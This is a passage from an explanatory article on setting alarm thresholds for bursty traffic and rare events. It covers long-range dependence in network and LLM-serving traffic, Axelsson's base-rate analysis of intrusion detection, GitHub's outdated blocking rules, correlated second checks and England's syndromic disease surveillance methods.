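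Bellcore's measurements also weaken the case for a standard remedy for false alarms, which is to require several violations before raising an alarm. Brutlag's system at WebTV required seven violations in nine measurements. If each minute independently had a 1.8% chance of a violation, ordinary traffic would meet that condition less than once in 10,000 years. That calculation doesn't apply to dependent traffic, where one violation makes another much more likely in the next few minutes. Requiring several violations still removes isolated spikes, but the operator has to run the rule on past traffic to find the remaining false alarm rate.

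### Whether busy links smooth out

Leland and colleagues' most disputed claim was that combining more senders usually makes traffic burstier. They based it on *H*, which was higher in busy hours than in quiet ones. All their recordings came from one company, and links soon became much faster.

Morris and Lin (2000), in *Variance of Aggregated Web Traffic*, found that combined web traffic smoothed out as quickly as Poisson traffic would, although it wasn't Poisson. Cao, Cleveland and colleagues (2002), in *Internet Traffic Tends Toward Poisson and Independent as the Load Increases*, tested this on 2,526 recordings from 15 links. The quietest recording averaged about six active connections and the busiest more than 16,000. The standard deviation of the packet count, relative to its average, fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of connections, so a link with 100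 times as many connections had relative fluctuations about a tenth as large.

The correlations over time, however, were no weaker on busy links than on quiet ones. The dependence in the packet counts corresponds to an *H* of about 0.91. Cao and colleagues concluded that stretches of above-average traffic last just as long on a busy link but rise less far above the average.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because *H* measures how slowly fluctuations average out over time, not how large they are. Their size affects how high a monitor's threshold must be. If the standard deviation is 40% of the average on a link with 100 connections, a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 2.2 times the average. With 10,000 connections it would be 1.12 times, so a large service can detect a much smaller surge relative to its average. Cao and colleagues also found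 that counts came close to a bell curve only at high loads, and that a log-normal distribution fitted better at lower loads. Fixed thresholds therefore suit large services best and small sites worst, although false alarms can cluster at both.

Researchers also disagree about very short time scales. About ten years after the first Bellcore results, *A Nonstationary Poisson View of Internet Traffic* reported that packets on a major backbone link fitted the Poisson model at scales below a second, but that the average rate kept shifting over several seconds. Fontugne and colleagues found that traffic on the Japanese link was still bursty below a second. That link had a limit of 150 megabits per second on its average traffic, so it may have combined traffic from too few senders for the bursts to even out.

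Variation over seconds and minutes matters more for most alarms, and the evidence for long-range dependence at those timescales is strong. Fontugne and colleagues analyzed 1,176 recordings of 15 minutes each, made between 2001 and 2014. *H* was about 0.86 before the link's 2006 upgrade and about 0.94 afterwards. In the three-day recording, the same pattern held at timescales from half a second to nine hours.

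Changes in the average rate over the day, to which some critics attribute such results, can't explain much of the variation over seconds to minutes. Park and Willinger grant that traffic at 3 p.m. and 3 a.m. comes from different behavior, which can mislead some methods of estimating *H*. But Fontugne and colleagues divided the three days into six-hour blocks, estimated *H* from fluctuations lasting between one second and 17 minutes, and got about 0.92 in both daytime and nighttime blocks. A daily cycle changes little in 17 minutes, so a forecast based on the time of day can't remove these fluctuations.

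### Requests to language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that traffic to services running large language models is bursty. They usually measure burstiness by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests. This value is 1 for Poisson traffic and higher when requests bunch together.

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud. Over short periods, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests was often above 1, but no single distribution described all the gaps. The company's large, medium and small general models each had a different best-fitting distribution. Requests to the largest model were bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady on Thursday and Friday, so a threshold based on traffic at the end of one week could have caused many false alarms at the start of the next.

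A few of the largest clients caused most of the bursts, while most clients were stable and predictable. Traffic to a role-playing model, which people mostly use by chatting, was steady throughout the day studied. Xiang and colleagues think the bursts in traffic to general models come partly from programs that submit requests in batches. At Bellcore, however, automatic traffic had been the steadier kind. How evenly machines send traffic depends on what their owners use them for, so burstiness is weak evidence of automation.

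Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, studied 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users between April 2025 and April 2026. Most of the platform's models had bursty traffic, and models with more requests weren't necessarily steadier. This differs from what Cao and colleagues found on internet links, probably because many models, including popular ones, got most of their requests from a few users. Averaging smooths traffic only when there are many independent senders of similar size. In many cases, busy periods also tended to follow busy periods, which would make false alarms cluster.

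One popular model had little traffic until the middle of a month, when many users became active at the same times. Counting distinct users would have suggested a flash crowd. Nixon and colleagues suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications may instead have been spreading their requests over several accounts to stay within the platform's limits. Ticket brokers use many accounts for a similar reason.

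Total traffic on the platform followed a clear daily and weekly cycle, but traffic to individual models can be much harder to forecast. *Prism* (2025) compared each model's request rate on consecutive days, using recordings from two commercial providers and the evaluation site Chatbot Arena, and found the rates highly unpredictable. A baseline for the whole service may therefore work well even if baselines for individual models fail.

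The choice of interval matters here too. *FineServe* (2026) reports that a common way of modeling the gaps between requests misses bursts lasting only milliseconds. Request counts can also hide differences in work, because the prompts in Nixon and colleagues' data ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

These studies establish burstiness but not self-similarity, because none reports an *H*. Leland and colleagues had warned against relying on the coefficient of variation. If the gaps have a heavy enough tail, their theoretical variance is infinite and the measured coefficient depends on how much data one collects, so values from studies of different lengths may not be comparable.

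### Alarm rules that fit bursty traffic

An operator can avoid assuming a bell curve by setting the threshold at an empirical quantile, a level that past traffic exceeded a chosen share of the time. For one false alarm a day with one-minute checks, the threshold is the level that traffic exceeded in one minute out of 1,440, or roughly the 99.93rd percentile. This works for any shape of distribution but needs a lot of data. A month of records for one hour of the day contains 1,800 minutes, and only one or two would be above that level. Because high counts cluster, those minutes may all come from a single busy spell, so data from many separate days is better.

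With less data, the operator can calculate the average and standard deviation of the logarithms of the counts and set the threshold on that scale. If the median is 1,000 requests and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.5, a threshold three standard deviations above the average logarithm is 4,482 requests. The usual calculation, which uses the raw counts, gives 2,945. If the counts are log-normal, the first threshold causes about two false alarms a day and the second causes about 22.

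Either threshold should vary with the time of day, as a seasonal baseline does. Alasmar and colleagues advise fitting a separate distribution to each part of the day, and they tested this with 15-minute periods.

Each time scale also needs its own threshold, based on past traffic counted at that scale. A one-minute threshold can catch a short flood like the 87-second attack on the betting site, while a threshold for hourly averages can catch a smaller but persistent rise. Dividing the one-minute standard deviation by √60 (about 7.7) would make the hourly threshold much too low. At an *H* of 0.85, the correct divisor is about 1.8.

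The findings from Alibaba support separate thresholds for the largest clients of language-model services. A batch from one of these clients can then raise an alarm only if such batches are unusual for that client, without widening the normal range for everyone else.

Fontugne and colleagues' method can keep unusual senders out of the baseline. They divided the traffic into 16 groups, keeping all packets from the same source address together, and took the median result across groups. During the three-day recording, a research project probed millions of networks from a single address. The probes distorted the statistics for total traffic but barely affected the median.

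An operator could use the same division to investigate a surge. If one group rises far above the others, a few senders are probably responsible. If all 16 rise together, the cause could be a crowd or an attack from many machines. But the method can fail when a worm spreads widely. At its peak in the mid-2000s, the Sasser worm accounted for 68% of the packets on the Japanese link, and its traffic looked normal compared with the median.

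## Axelsson's calculation: why rare events drown in false alarms

A threshold that fits bursty traffic can keep the false alarm rate at whatever level the operator chooses. But if harmful events are rare, most alarms may still be false, because even a small share of the many harmless events can outnumber all the harmful ones. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson calculated how serious this problem is for intrusion detection systems, programs that search records of computer activity for signs of a break-in.

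### Bayes' rule for alarms

Precision depends on the base rate π, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* cases, π*N* are harmful, and *d*π*N* of those raise an alarm. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless, but *f*(1 − π)*N* of them raise an alarm too. Therefore

precision = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π)).

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given an intrusion into the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. When harmful events are rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so an alarm has even odds of being real only if *f* is about as small as *d*π.

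People tend to overlook the base rate, π, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and in a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The journal version begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

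Axelsson then imagined a small network with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. He treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the system detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
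|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 makes 98% of alarms false here. Better detection helps little. In the top row, going from 70% to perfect detection raises the share of alarms that are real by only nine percentage points. With perfect detection, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises that share by 50 points.

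Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirements, though he doubted that the tests represented real networks. His own numbers were also assumptions, which he chose because they seemed reasonable.

### How many false alarms people tolerate

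Axelsson also assumed that a security officer would stop taking alarms seriously once about half were false. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the assumption on 51 university volunteers. Each reviewed 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided which to pass on to a senior analyst. Half the alarms were false in one group and 86% were false in the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and the median precision of its decisions was 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the other group, but the two groups caught a similar share of the real alarms.

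Most of the drop in precision comes from the second group's lower base rate of real alarms. Suppose people pass on 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. The first group would then pass on 20 real alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 0.80. The second group saw only 7 real alarms and 43 false ones, so it would pass on 5.6 real and 8.6 false, a precision of 0.39. Both groups made correct decisions about three quarters of the time. The extra false alarms made people slower, but there is little sign that they worsened people's judgment. An hour-long session can't show whether someone would start ignoring alarms after months of them, which was Axelsson's main worry.

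### Runaway events among a thousand services

The same arithmetic applies to surges. Suppose a company runs a thousand services, each with ten ordinary surges a year, and has five runaway events a year in total. A classifier that detects 95% of runaway events and flags 1% of ordinary surges would raise an average of 4.75 true alarms and 100 false ones a year, a precision of 4.5%.

Perfect detection would raise precision only to 4.8%. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 8.7%. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,100 ordinary surges. Health agencies that check many disease counts every week have a similar problem with false alarms. A surge that raises no alarm, however, is very likely to be ordinary. In four years, the classifier misses one runaway event, while nearly 40,000 ordinary surges raise no alarm.

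The company would also struggle to prove that its classifier was this good. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%, it would need to test the classifier on about 6,000 ordinary surges without a false alarm, which is seven months of surges from all thousand services. The detection rate would be even harder to establish, because a classifier that caught all five runaway events in its first year could still have a true detection rate as low as 55%.

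### Testing detectors at realistic base rates

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which attacks are far more common than in real use, and this inflates precision. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect for programs that recognize phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They set each program to catch 90% of the phishing sites and varied how common those sites were. The best program's precision was 97% when phishing sites made up 24% of the collection. It fell to 54% at a base rate of 1% and to 9% at 0.05%, the base rate in the surge example. The weakest program's precision at 0.05% was 1.5%.

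Other summary scores can hide the problem completely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), several detectors had an F1 score of about 0.97 on a collection with few attacks, yet 57% of their alarms were false. The score was an average weighted by class size, so it mostly reflected the many harmless cases. The F1 score for attacks alone was 0.59.

A dataset with too many attacks can even make a useless detector look good. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) used one in which 97.6% of the test events were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 97.6%. One simple detector flagged 59% of the harmless events and still scored slightly higher than a rival that flagged fewer of them.

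Precision is easy to recalculate for the base rate expected in use, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does for monitors of AI agents, but the result is only as accurate as the error rates used. For example, a false alarm rate measured on quiet traffic will be too low for a day with a flash crowd.

### GitHub's outdated protections

A rule's precision can also fall after it is deployed. In early 2026, people following ordinary links to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, received "too many requests" errors after making only a handful of requests. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* traces the errors to rules that its staff had added during past abuse incidents and never removed. The rules were based on patterns strongly associated with abuse at the time, but some legitimate logged-out visitors matched them too.

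In the hour before the cleanup, the rules wrongly blocked 0.003–0.004% of all requests. At that rate, a site with a billion requests a day would wrongly refuse 30,000 to 40,000 of them daily. The harm probably fell unevenly, because the rules blocked every request that met their conditions. A person whose software happened to match could have been refused repeatedly while nearly everyone else noticed nothing.

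GitHub didn't say how much abuse the rules were still stopping, so readers can't calculate their precision. Suppose the rules wrongly refused 35,000 requests a day, both during an attack and after it. If they also caught a million attack requests a day during the attack, 97% of their refusals would have been correct. Once the attackers left and the rules caught only 1,000 abusive requests a day, that share would have fallen to 3%. This drop could happen without any change in the rules' error rates, but at GitHub those rates probably did change, because the company says that legitimate tools and habits had changed as well.

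GitHub staff learned of the problem from complaints on social media, then had to match logs from several systems to find out which layer had refused the requests. InfoQ's *GitHub Reworks Layered Defenses after Legacy Protections Block Legitimate Traffic* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of layered defenses. GitHub now plans to treat emergency rules as temporary unless somebody documents a decision to keep them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to detection rules to silence false alarms also pile up and persist, and an outdated exception can hide a real attack.

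### What counts as one case, and as a real event

Axelsson's argument depends on the unit of the false-alarm rate. The 1% in the surge example is per ordinary surge. If it were per service per year, there would be only ten false alarms, and about a third of all alarms would be real.

Counting by a larger unit, such as a service instead of a surge, does not by itself make a monitor more precise, because the false alarm rate must be recalculated for that unit. A service with ten surges a year and a 1% risk of a false alarm at each has nearly a 10% chance of at least one. About 95 harmless services would raise an alarm during the year, and precision would still be about 5%. Precision does improve if false alarms recur in the same services. If all 100 came from 20 services with odd traffic, an engineer would have about 25 services to examine, 5 of them with a real problem.

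The definition of a real event matters at least as much. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the security team of a US supercomputing center, whose network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only about 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% related to failed attempts, so precision is either about 0.01% or more than 27%, depending on whether a failed attempt counts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the center had ordered. A volume alarm set off by a flash crowd is much like a benign trigger.

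Alert counts also overstate some attacks and understate others. Three successful attacks between 2020 and 2022 set off 12 alerts, 1,101 alerts and 1 alert. Nearly all of the 1,101 came from a single hijacked server that kept trying to log in to other machines. A monitor can also produce many alerts and still miss attacks. The network monitor couldn't detect four of the eleven successful attacks since 2018.

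### Grouping related alarms

The center's software handled about 45% of alerts automatically, which left about 13,000 a day for a team of nine. The slower group of volunteers needed 21 seconds per alarm, and at that rate the remaining alerts would take 77 hours of work a day. That is too many to review one at a time, but many of the alerts share a cause.

In the surge example, suppose 60 of the 100 false alarms come from three public holidays, with 20 services surging on each. Treating each holiday as one case leaves 43 harmless cases instead of 100 and raises precision from 4.5% to 10%. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) took a similar approach to alarms about programs on company computers. It grouped related programs so that an analyst had to check only one in each group, and one detector's false alarm rate fell from about 25% to about 10%. A simpler measure is to limit how often a rule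 can repeat an alarm. In *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), rules without such a limit caused significantly more work for analysts.

Grouping alarms can hide a real problem. If a runaway process starts in one service on a public holiday, an engineer who dismisses the holiday's alarms as a group will also dismiss the alarm for that process.

### A second check

Operators can also run a second check on everything the first one flags. GitHub's rules blocked a request only if it matched a suspicious technical fingerprint and then a rule about behavior on the site. Only 0.5–0.9% of the fingerprint matches also met the behavior rule, so blocking on the fingerprint alone would have refused 110 to 200 times as many requests.

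The gain is easiest to calculate with the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Multiplying the odds before an alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. The surge classifier's ratio is 95 (0.95/0.01), so it turns odds of 5 to 10,000 into 475 to 10,000, or about 1 to 21. A second check with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a ratio of 18. If the two checks' errors are independent, adding the second raises the odds to about 0.86 to 1 and precision to 46%, but the two together detect only 85.5% of runaway events instead of 95%.

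Independence is a strong assumption. *Agentic Security* (2026), which deals with automated security testing, describes a second check that sometimes just copies the first one's mistakes. In a simplified version, the second check repeats the first verdict on a certain share of the alarms and judges the rest independently:

| Share of alarms on which the second check repeats the first verdict | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
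|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 5 | 46% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 14.5 | 23% |
| 25% | 4.4 | 29 | 13% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 52.5 | 8% |
| All | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |

Copying on one alarm in ten is enough to halve the precision.

This happens in medical testing. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (Newman and Kohn, 2018) discusses two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, extra fluid at the back of the neck and a missing nasal bone, in 5,556 fetuses, about 6% of which had the condition. The signs have likelihood ratios of 7 and 27.8, so if they were independent, a fetus with both would have a 92.5% chance of having Down syndrome. Of the fetuses with both signs, 81% actually had it. Among unaffected fetuses, the nasal bone was missing in 2.0% of those without the neck sign but 7.5% of those with it, probably because some healthy fetuses develop slowly and show both.

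An ordinary surge can set off two checks at once. If a popular news site links to a new page on an obscure site, a check for visitors from unfamiliar networks and a check for requests to unfamiliar pages would both raise false alarms. Requiring two positive results usually raises precision, but Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that it may not when the results are highly correlated. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, conclude that tests that tend to make the same mistakes produce more false alarms than they would if their errors were independent. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. After a test based on traffic patterns, an engineer could look for a public event that explains the surge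 or trace which program is sending the extra requests.

Waiting is another form of second check. Suppose 90% of the ordinary surges that raise an alarm end within an hour, but only 20% of runaway events do. An operator who waits an hour has 10 false alarms and 3.8 real ones left, a precision of 28%, but the runaway events do damage during that hour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates the optimal length of time to wait before acting on an alarm from an intrusion detection system. The ideal policy is hard to apply, so the paper also derives a simpler one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than "m-strike" policies, where the defender acts after a fixed number of alarms. Brutlag's rule at WebTV is a type of m-strike policy, and in bursty traffic its repeated violations aren't independent evidence.

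### When false alarms are worth their cost

A precision of 4.5% means about 21 false alarms for every real one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the operator responds to an alarm and how much harm a real event would do. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes a similar point about warnings of faked video calls, where an extra identity check may be fine in one setting and too disruptive in another.

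Suppose that stopping a runaway event early saves $50,000 and that having an engineer investigate an alarm costs $500. Investigating pays if more than 1% of alarms are real (500/50,000). Investigating all 105 alarms a year costs about $52,000 and saves about $237,000. Now suppose the company instead blocks the traffic automatically, and each mistaken block loses $20,000 in sales. Blocking pays only if precision is above 20,000/(20,000 + 50,000), or 29%. At 4.5% precision, blocking would save about $237,000 a year but lose about $2 million in sales.

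If a runaway event would instead cost $10 million, the company could afford 500 mistaken blocks for each real event it stopped, and it would be right to block when an alarm had a 4.5% chance of being real. This calculation assumes that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first. If engineers tire of false alarms and ignore half of all alarms, the effective detection rate falls from 95% to 47.5%.

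The harm from each kind of error also determines whether a second check is worth running, since the check helps only if its result could change the decision. In Newman and Kohn's example, a fetus with a visible nasal bone has a 2% chance of Down syndrome, which rises to 11% if the neck sign is present. A doctor who would offer an invasive test at a risk of 5% or more should therefore check the neck, but one who would offer it only at 15% or more can skip the neck check.

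For the company with $50,000 at stake, a second check can make automatic blocking worthwhile. If the check's errors are independent of the classifier's, precision rises to 46%, and blocking after two positive results saves about $214,000 a year at a cost of $100,000. If the check repeats the classifier's result on 10% of alarms, precision is 23% and automatic blocking loses money again.

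## Disease surveillance in England: outbreaks against seasonal illness

Health agencies have dealt with rare events and frequent false alarms for decades. In syndromic surveillance, they monitor counts of symptoms, calls or visits to detect outbreaks before laboratories confirm any diagnoses. They have to pick out a few dozen cases of food poisoning from the colds, flu and stomach bugs that return every year, which is similar to telling a runaway process from ordinary surges.

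According to Elliot, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, England's system for monitoring illness through patient contacts began in 1999 as a pilot in a single region, where staff typed weekly faxes about "cold or flu" calls into a spreadsheet. By 2024 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) was analyzing more than 200,000 patient contacts every working day from six systems, which cover services such as the NHS 111 helpline, family doctors and emergency departments. The agency tracked more than 140 indicators, including breathing problems, diarrhea and heart conditions.

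### Weekdays, holidays and flu seasons

These counts depend on when people can get care as well as on how many are ill. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) reports that contacts with NHS 111 and out-of-hours doctors nearly double at weekends. Ordinary doctors' offices close then and are busiest around Monday, with a smaller peak around Friday. The same stomach bug can therefore cause a Saturday peak in one series and a Monday peak in another. UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance summary* (2026) for the last week of August notes that NHS 111 contacts also rose over the holiday weekend, as usual.

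The flu season also changes shape from year to year. In *Syndromic surveillance*, Hafen, Anderson and colleagues (2009) studied visits for breathing complaints at 30 emergency departments in Indiana. Flu produced a single peak in some winters, but many hospitals had two in 2006–07. A baseline that averages several winters could merge two peaks into one and fit neither kind of winter.

### The Farrington algorithm

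The Farrington algorithm, which dates from 1996, is a common choice at European public health institutes. They mostly use it on weekly reports of confirmed infections, but the same calculation works for symptoms. Unkel, Farrington and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks*, and Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2016), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, describe these steps:

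1. **Select comparable weeks.** The program takes the same week in each of the past several years, plus a few weeks on either side. With five years and three weeks on either side, that makes 35 past counts. Comparing October only with other Octobers allows for the season without a seasonal formula.
2. **Fit a regression.** The expected count μ follows log μₜ = α + β*t*, where β is a trend over time. The variance is φμₜ, with φ at least 1. In a Poisson model φ is exactly 1, but disease counts usually vary more than that.
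3. **Reduce the weight of past outbreaks.** The program finds past counts that lie well above the fitted line, gives them less weight and fits the line again. Otherwise an outbreak three years ago would raise this year's limit.
4. **Calculate an upper limit.** With *v* as the variance of the estimated μ, and *z* set by the false alarm rate the agency will accept, the limit is

*U* = μ × [1 + (2/3) × *z* × √(φμ + *v*) / μ]^(3/2).

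5. **Compare.** The program raises an alarm if this week's count is above *U*.

The power of 3/2 allows for the skew in small counts. Suppose the expected count is 40, φ is 2, *v* is 4 and *z* is 2.58, which should give a false alarm about once in 200 weeks. The limit is then about 66 cases. If φ were set to 1, the limit would be 58, and a series whose true φ was 2 would cross it much more often than intended.

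Unkel and colleagues point out that reducing the weight of past outbreaks shrinks their effect on the baseline but doesn't remove it. Because the program judges each week separately, it detects sudden outbreaks better than gradual ones. Ten extra cases a week for six weeks might never trigger an alarm if the weekly limit is 66. For gradual outbreaks, Salmon and colleagues describe cumulative methods that add up the evidence from successive weeks.

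A later version, Farrington Flexible, aims to reduce false alarms without missing more outbreaks.

| | Original | Farrington Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Weeks near the same date in earlier years | All weeks of earlier years, but not the latest 26 weeks |
| Season | Choice of weeks | A separate level for each of ten parts of the year |
| Trend | Only if statistically significant | Nearly always |
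| Past counts that lose weight | More than 1 standardized unit above the line | More than 2.58 units above the line |
| Upper limit | Bell curve after a power transformation | Negative binomial distribution, which allows for skew and extra variance |

The original version reduced the weight of many ordinary high counts, so it underestimated how much the data varied and set the limit too low. Leaving out the latest 26 weeks keeps an outbreak that has already begun from entering its own baseline, as the event traffic did in the Holt-Winters example.

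Salmon and colleagues ran both versions on German reports of one type of salmonella in 2011, when contaminated sprouts caused an outbreak. The new version raised fewer alarms and still detected an outbreak that summer. They also tried a simple American method, which compares each count with the previous seven. It detected the sprout outbreak, but including those cases in its baseline raised its alarm threshold so much that it would have missed a smaller outbreak soon afterwards.

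### Accuracy against speed

Noufaily and colleagues compared Farrington Flexible with RAMMIE, which England's health agency developed for the London 2012 Olympics and still used in 2024. RAMMIE is a regression on daily counts with terms for the weekday, the month and public holidays. They also tested four versions of the American method, EARS.

The researchers simulated both the background data and the outbreaks. They designed 16 kinds of series to represent the more than 12,000 monitored in England, and generated each kind 100 times. They inserted an outbreak lasting about three weeks into the last 49 weeks of each series. Specificity is the share of outbreak-free days on which a method raised no alarm.

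| Method | Specificity | Days with a false alarm, per series per year |
|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 98.1% | 7 |
| EARS-NB | 96.9% | 11 |
| RAMMIE | 95.3% | 17 |
| EARS-C1 | 92.2% | 28 |
| EARS-C2 | 83.4% | 61 |
| EARS-C3 | 81.2% | 69 |

Among the methods with a specificity above 90%, Farrington Flexible had the highest sensitivity, while RAMMIE detected the most outbreaks and typically did so two to three days earlier. Both results are possible because the study measured sensitivity as the share of outbreak days with an alarm. If an outbreak lasts 20 days, a method that raises alarms only on days 2, 6 and 11 has a sensitivity of 15%. A method that raises an alarm every day from day 5 onward has a sensitivity of 80%, even though its first alarm comes three days later.

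Farrington Flexible was slower because the researchers adapted it to daily data by using seven-day totals. If a clinic normally has 100 visits a day and one day brings 150, the daily count rises by 50% but the seven-day total rises by only 7%. Once the total includes several high days, it stays high, so the alarms continue. Noufaily and colleagues suggest building a version with its own weekday terms, which might be faster.

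Some of RAMMIE's false alarms may have been useful. Its specificity was especially low on three series, two of which contained a simulated flu or hay fever season that arrived at a different time each year. An alarm about the start of the flu season counted as false, though a health agency might well want it.

### False alarm rates that change with the season

An average specificity can hide large changes over the year. In *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks*, Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues (2007) tested five standard methods on 12 years of visits for breathing problems at a children's hospital. They set each method to an average specificity of 85%, or about one false alarm a week. Four of the five raised more false alarms in winter and the fewest in June and July. Two methods ignored the day of the week and did worst on Sundays, when the emergency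 department was busy.

The four methods had added the same margin to the expected count all year, although visits varied much more in winter. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 visits in winter and 4 in summer, and the margin is 12. The winter threshold is then 1.5 standard deviations above the expected count, and about one ordinary day in 15 exceeds it. The summer threshold is 3 standard deviations above, and only about one ordinary day in 740 exceeds it. Someone who knows only the average false-alarm rate for the year will trust winter alarms too much and summer alarms too little.

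This also distorted the detection rates. When the researchers added artificial outbreaks to the data, some methods detected more of them in winter, when the background was noisiest, but only because their winter thresholds were too low. To fix this, Wieland and colleagues forecast the variance as well as the expected count, and their method's false alarm rate showed no significant change by weekday, month or year. At a specificity of about 97%, it detected 58% of outbreaks that added five patients a day for a week, compared with 36% to 42% for the four methods with a fixed margin. The evidence comes from one hospital, and the method had six years of past data to learn from.

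A simpler remedy is to use different thresholds in different seasons. Li, Lai and colleagues (2012) tried this in *Adjusting outbreak detection algorithms for surveillance during epidemic and non-epidemic periods*, applying three EARS methods to reports of hand, foot and mouth disease in Shandong, China. The false alarm rate outside the epidemic season fell by nearly half, and the methods detected outbreaks as often and as early as before.

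In Shandong the improvement came in the quiet season, whereas the American hospital's false alarms were worst in the busy season. The length of the baseline may explain the difference. EARS estimates the usual variation from only seven counts, so when cases are few, a very small increase can trigger an alarm. For example, if the counts are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, their standard deviation is about 0.5, and a day with three cases is 3.5 standard deviations above their average.

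### Thousands of series at once

Even a method with a stable false alarm rate produces many false alarms if an agency applies it to enough series. Suppose an agency monitors 12 syndromes in each of 150 areas, which makes 1,800 series. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the agency can expect 18 false alarms a day.

The table shows the effect of raising the threshold, assuming that ordinary counts follow a bell curve and that an outbreak adds three standard deviations to one area's count.

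| False alarms a day, all 1,800 series | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting the outbreak that day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 1 | 3.26 | 40% |
| 1 every 20 days | 4.03 | 15% |

An agency that wanted only one false alarm every 20 days would miss most outbreaks of this size on any given day. The false alarms would also cluster, because a cold spell or a flu wave affects many areas at once. One day might bring 60 alarms and the next few days none.

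England has more series than this because it divides the counts by source, syndrome, area and age. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, report more than 12,000 series and about 100 alarms a day. The system raises an alarm when a count exceeds the upper end of a 99% prediction interval. If the models were exactly right and every series reported daily, chance alone would produce about 60 alarms a day if the remaining 1% were split evenly above and below the interval, or 120 if it all lay above. The actual number is therefore about what one would expect with no outbreaks.

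### How analysts sort the alarms

England's health agency accepts this number of alarms and relies on people to sort them. Lake and colleagues describe a process in two stages. An analyst first gives each alarm a score from 0 to 3 on four points:

- how large the excess is
- whether the alarm repeats a recent one
- whether other sources show the same rise
- whether the rise runs against the national trend

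If the total is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually reviews the alarm. The consultant considers whether the rise is unusual for the season, is concentrated in an unexpected place, affects one age group or involves more severe illness. The consultant then decides whether to alert public health colleagues, keep monitoring or do nothing.

Between August 2013 and October 2015, analysts assessed 67,505 alarms this way. They issued an alert for 62 and monitored another 380, so only about one alarm in 150 led to any action. In Noufaily and colleagues' simulation, RAMMIE had a precision of 99%. The researchers had put an outbreak in every series, which is far more than occur in real life, and they warned that the figure therefore meant little.

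Lake and colleagues also tested whether software could do some of the sorting. Their simplest classifier picked out 864 of the 67,505 alarms, including 365 of the 442 that had led to an alert or monitoring. That would save a lot of work, but the classifier relied partly on human judgment. Its inputs included the analysts' scores and whether they had called in a consultant, which was among the best predictors of the final decision. It was also trained and scored on the analysts' decisions, which nobody had checked against a list of real outbreaks, so missing an outbreak that the analysts had missed counted as correct.

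Analysts also added about 0.1% of the recorded events by hand, after noticing something odd in the data that the alarm thresholds had missed.

In its summary for late August 2026, UKHSA describes a sharp rise on Friday, August 28, in flu-like illness among patients of out-of-hours doctors. Most of those affected were 65 or older and lived in one region, so the agency thought a small local outbreak was likely, perhaps in a care home.

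### When news fills the waiting rooms

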